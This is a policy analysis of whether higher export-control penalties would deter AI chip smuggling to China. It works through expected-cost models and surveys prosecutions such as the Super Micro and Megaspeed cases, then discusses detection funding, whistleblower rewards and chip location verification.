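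Under the guidelines, heavier fines seem unlikely to discourage companies from reporting their own violations, at least if the companies care only about the expected cost. Suppose an undisclosed violation would be discovered with probability p, and BIS imposes the full base penalty. In an egregious case, disclosure costs V and silence has an expected cost of p × 2 × V, so disclosure is cheaper when p is above 50%. Raising the multiplier to four doubles both costs, so the threshold stays at 50%.

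For less serious violations, a higher maximum could even encourage disclosure. BIS treats a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. If hiding a violation turns an ordinary case into an egregious one, the company can either disclose it and pay a certain fine of 0.5 × V, or hide it and risk a fine of 2 × V today or 4 × V under the bill. Disclosure then costs less on average when p exceeds 25% today, or 12.5% under the bill. But a company may not trust BIS to treat its disclosed violation as ordinary, and it might stay silent because an egregious label would cost it up to 2 × V under the bill even after disclosure.

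Bosch's treatment should encourage other companies to report their own violations. The Justice Department declined to prosecute and, according to Holland & Knight, cited the fine from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as evidence that regulatory remedies were adequate. In a BIS statement, Peters called the settlement an example of "the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure".

### Whether large fines deter other companies

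Research on corporate crime gives limited support to relying on fines. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of dozens of studies and found the clearest benefits where regulators used several measures together. The evidence for punishment on its own was weaker. Regular inspections combined with cooperation or education also looked promising. These results come from other areas of regulation and mostly concern established companies, so they are a better guide to firms like Bosch than to smugglers' shell companies.

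NYU's *The New Era of Export Enforcement* draws a more hopeful comparison, with the US law against bribing foreign officials. Companies gave that law little attention until prosecutors began winning very large settlements, including $450 million in criminal fines from Siemens and three subsidiaries in 2008. The law then became one of the main compliance concerns of large companies. But those companies faced determined prosecutors as well as large fines, so it is unclear from this history how much the fines achieved by themselves.

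The Bosch order contains a small test of the same idea. In June 2023 a prospective supplier told Bosch's sensor subsidiary that it could not sell Huawei any product containing the supplier's chips without authorisation. The supplier explained the rule and described Seagate's $300 million fine, imposed two months earlier. A Bosch compliance employee wrongly dismissed the warning as the supplier's "internal policy", and the subsidiary kept selling sensors to Huawei until September 2024.

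## The Super Micro case and other smuggling prosecutions

Known cases against AI chip smugglers are nearly all criminal, so the bill's higher maximum civil penalties could affect smugglers only if BIS also fined them and collected the money. The largest prosecution so far, over servers made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer, is a good indication of how often BIS would do both.

### The Super Micro case

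In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Super Micro's AI servers to China without licences. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang got a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Company-1, and finally to buyers in China.

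Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China over about three weeks in April and May 2025. That amount is more than the total civil and criminal penalties that BIS reported for 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and undermined the audits. Prosecutors also say the group used false documents and decoy equipment to mislead the company's auditors in August 2025 and a Commerce Department inspector that December. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement whether the audits, the inspection or something else first alerted investigators.

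Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate ECRA, and up to five years on each of two other conspiracy charges. Current law already allows financial penalties larger than any of them could probably pay. If the gain was 30% of $2.5 billion, the general sentencing law would allow a fine of $1.5 billion, on top of forfeiture. BIS could in principle seek a civil fine of $5 billion for deals of that size. The bill would raise that limit to $10 billion for a similar future scheme, but the increase would make no practical difference to an individual who could not pay $5 billion.

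Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027, almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

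Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. The company had broken export controls before (Fortune, 2026). In a similar case, the higher civil maximum would matter much more to the manufacturer than to the smugglers, because the manufacturer has money and wants to keep exporting. A board that fears a larger fine has more reason to let compliance staff overrule a senior executive. BIS would still have to establish that the company committed a violation, which could depend on whether the law attributes its executives' knowledge to the company.

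### Other prosecutions

The next largest American case is against Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him in October 2026. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

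In the $170 million Thai case, the alleged crime was an attempt. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* identifies the accused as Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, and the intended supplier as a California hardware company. A careful seller can stop such a deal before any chips leave the country, while investigators will rarely recover chips after they have been exported.

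Two earlier cases involved small companies inside the United States. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports by ALX Solutions, the company behind the 21 shipments on the House China committee's list. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case in which prosecutors charged four US residents with conspiring to export Nvidia chips. The four allegedly got 400 older A100 chips to China before law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

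In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Investigators in the wider operation seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, so prosecutors were already relying on the general sentencing law to exceed ECRA's $1 million limit.

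In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. They allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers, which went on to Malaysia. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as an ECRA conviction.

Sentences for export offences have been far below these maximums. The 50 convictions in 2021 brought an average of less than two years in prison and about $56,000 in fines. Many of those cases probably involved goods worth far less than a shipment of AI servers, so judges may well be harsher with chip smugglers. But no court has sentenced anyone in the Super Micro case yet, and a smuggler considering a similar deal has little reason to expect 20 years in prison.

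The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in November that they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also reported an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the previous administration. But that figure covers all export cases, and the largest recent fines were against established companies such as Applied Materials and Cadence.

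### The Megaspeed investigation

The two departments issued that statement because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities suspect of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. The case became widely known in November 2026, when the press reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive (The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026).

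The Megaspeed investigation has been slow, and the reason matters for enforcement. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over. By December 1, 2026, it had announced no charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

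Accounts of the delay differ. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's work stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted investigators. Much of that account relies on unnamed officials, who also say that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Either way, a higher maximum fine would not have sped up the investigation.

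Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believes computers containing Nvidia's chips are being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said there were also reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tougher penalties for smuggling could push more Chinese buyers towards renting computing power abroad, unless the government restricts that as well.

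### The chance of being caught

Nobody can directly measure how many chip smugglers escape, but a rough substitute is to divide the value of the deals in American prosecutions by the estimated value of all smuggled chips.

Excluding the Thai attempt, the American cases above cover about $3.0 billion of goods. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. At $30,000 per H100, that much computing power would be worth between $8.7 billion and $48 billion.

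| Epoch AI estimate | All American cases ($3.0 billion) | Without Super Micro ($0.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Low: $8.7 billion | 34% | 6% |
| High: $48 billion | 6% | 1% |

Grunewald and Fist's estimate for CNAS supports the same conclusion. Their median estimate for 2024 alone was about 140,000 smuggled chips, worth $4.2 billion at the same price, which is more than the total for every American case in the table.

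These percentages are only a rough guide to the probability p in the deterrence condition. They are too high in that the $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, not just the servers that prosecutors have traced to China, and a server's price includes much more than its chips. But investigators may still bring cases over deals from 2024 and 2025, and newer chips cost less than $30,000 per H100-equivalent, both of which make the percentages too low. The biggest problem is that one case accounts for five-sixths of the total, so prosecutors may have caught only a small share of the smugglers even if their cases cover a large share of the smuggled goods.

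A smuggler who is charged may also never pay the penalty, but the range is still useful for judging the bill. At a margin of 30%, the chance of having to pay, p, must exceed 15% to deter a smuggler today and 7.5% under the bill. If p is 6%, neither multiplier is enough, and if it is 34%, the present one already is. Doubling the multiplier changes the smuggler's decision only if p lies between 7.5% and 15% and he has the money to pay.

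### Offshore brokers and shell companies

Many smugglers do not have it, or keep it where American courts cannot reach it. Suppose that a broker has assets worth W within reach of the United States. However large the fine, he can lose no more than W, so fines deter him only when

p × W > r × V.

A broker who makes 30% on a $120 million order earns $36 million. If the US government can collect only the $5 million he has in an American bank, he would be $31 million ahead even if he were certain to be caught, no matter what multiple of the transaction's value the fine is set at.

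Seizing the goods avoids this problem. If a smuggler buys chips with his own money for V and investigators seize them with probability s, he loses V when they succeed and earns r × V when they fail. The deal loses money on average when

s > r/(1 + r),

which is about 23% at a margin of 30%. The Texas seizures came to almost a third of the alleged value of the deals, but that was after investigators had found the network. The rate across all smuggling must be much lower. Seizure also hurts the smuggler less if his Chinese customer has paid in advance, though it still keeps the chips out of China.

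The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, which makes it hard to bring Chang to trial. It does have treaties with Singapore and Malaysia. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so charges of fraud or smuggling may support extradition when a charge of breaking American export rules would not.

Being added to the Entity List would hurt Megaspeed more than it would hurt a shell company, because Megaspeed runs data centres. But BIS had not listed it by November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia had begun refusing to sell to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

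Foreign prosecutors can reach people whom American prosecutors cannot. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal server exports to China. They included a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Taiwan also plans to introduce prison terms specifically for illegal exports of advanced chips, so prosecutors would not have to base such cases on forgery. The threat of a few years in a Taiwanese prison would probably deter a broker living in Taipei more than the threat of 20 years in an American one.

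Washington can also target the initial sale to a middleman by requiring a licence for it. In late 2026, the Commerce Department said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for businesses based in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An unlicensed sale to a middleman in one of those countries would then be illegal in itself, so BIS could fine the American seller, which can pay, without having to prove that the chips later reached China.

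### Certainty and severity of punishment

Criminologists have long studied whether offenders respond more to the chance of punishment or to its severity. Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much stronger evidence that the chance of being caught deters crime. Making long prison terms longer seemed to deter little. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, reached a similar conclusion. It found that more police reliably meant less crime, while the evidence on harsher sentences was weaker.

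Most of that research concerns theft and violence, which many offenders commit on impulse. Chip smuggling takes months of planning, and smugglers know their costs and profits, so they should respond more to the size of a fine than burglars do to the length of a sentence. Offenders also feel a fine immediately, while many give little thought to the distant last years of a long prison term.

The finding about prison probably carries over better. ECRA already allows sentences of up to 20 years, and a smuggler who does not expect to be caught has little reason to care if Congress raises the maximum to 30. Becker's model also favours certainty when offenders like risk. Doubling the fine and doubling the chance of paying it deter a risk-neutral offender equally, but doubling the chance has more effect on a risk-seeking one. Smuggling seems likely to attract risk-seeking people.

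Export enforcement is less visible than a police patrol. Smugglers do not know how many investigators BIS has or whom they are watching, so better detection will deter them only once they hear about arrests and seizures.

### Funding, whistleblowers and location checks

More money for BIS is the most direct way to raise the chance of detection. Grunewald and Fist proposed an increase of $122 million a year, which is about 5% of what Company-1 spent on servers. Some of it would have to pay for better inspections as well as more of them. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, inspectors need to confirm that the machines work and contain the right chips, rather than just count boxes in a warehouse.

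Whistleblowers can expose what an inspector misses. The Super Micro scheme allegedly involved company insiders, executives at Company-1 and several brokers, any of whom could have reported it. A person who cares only about money will report when

a × q × F > K,

where a is the informant's share of the fine F, q is the chance that the government imposes and collects it, and K is the cost of speaking up, including a lost job or the risk of prosecution.

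Larger fines raise F, but this matters most for small deals. If informants received 10–30% of the fine, as in the American securities programme, the maximum fine on one $300,000 server would bring an informant $60,000–180,000 today and twice that under the bill. The extra money might persuade an employee who expects to lose a year's salary by coming forward. For the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks, the reward would already be $102–306 million, and doubling it is unlikely to persuade anyone who would not come forward for that much. The doubt in such large cases is about q, the chance that the government collects the fine.

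Paying rewards out of forfeited property as well as fines would help with that. At the same percentages, the $50 million seized in the Texas case could have funded rewards of $5–15 million without any change to the maximum penalties. Congress would also need to stop informants from waiting for a scheme to grow before reporting it, for example by cutting the reward for those who delay.

Location checks would make detection less dependent on people. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe the basic method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be on the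 Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, or in mainland China, which is farther.

Decoy servers could not pass this test, because they lack the chips and their keys. But the test does not cover chips already in China whose owners never install the software, and it fails if somebody extracts a key. A missing answer does not prove smuggling, since the owner may have switched the machine off. It would still give BIS a reason to inspect that buyer within days of the chips' disappearance, while the seller can still hold back the next shipment.
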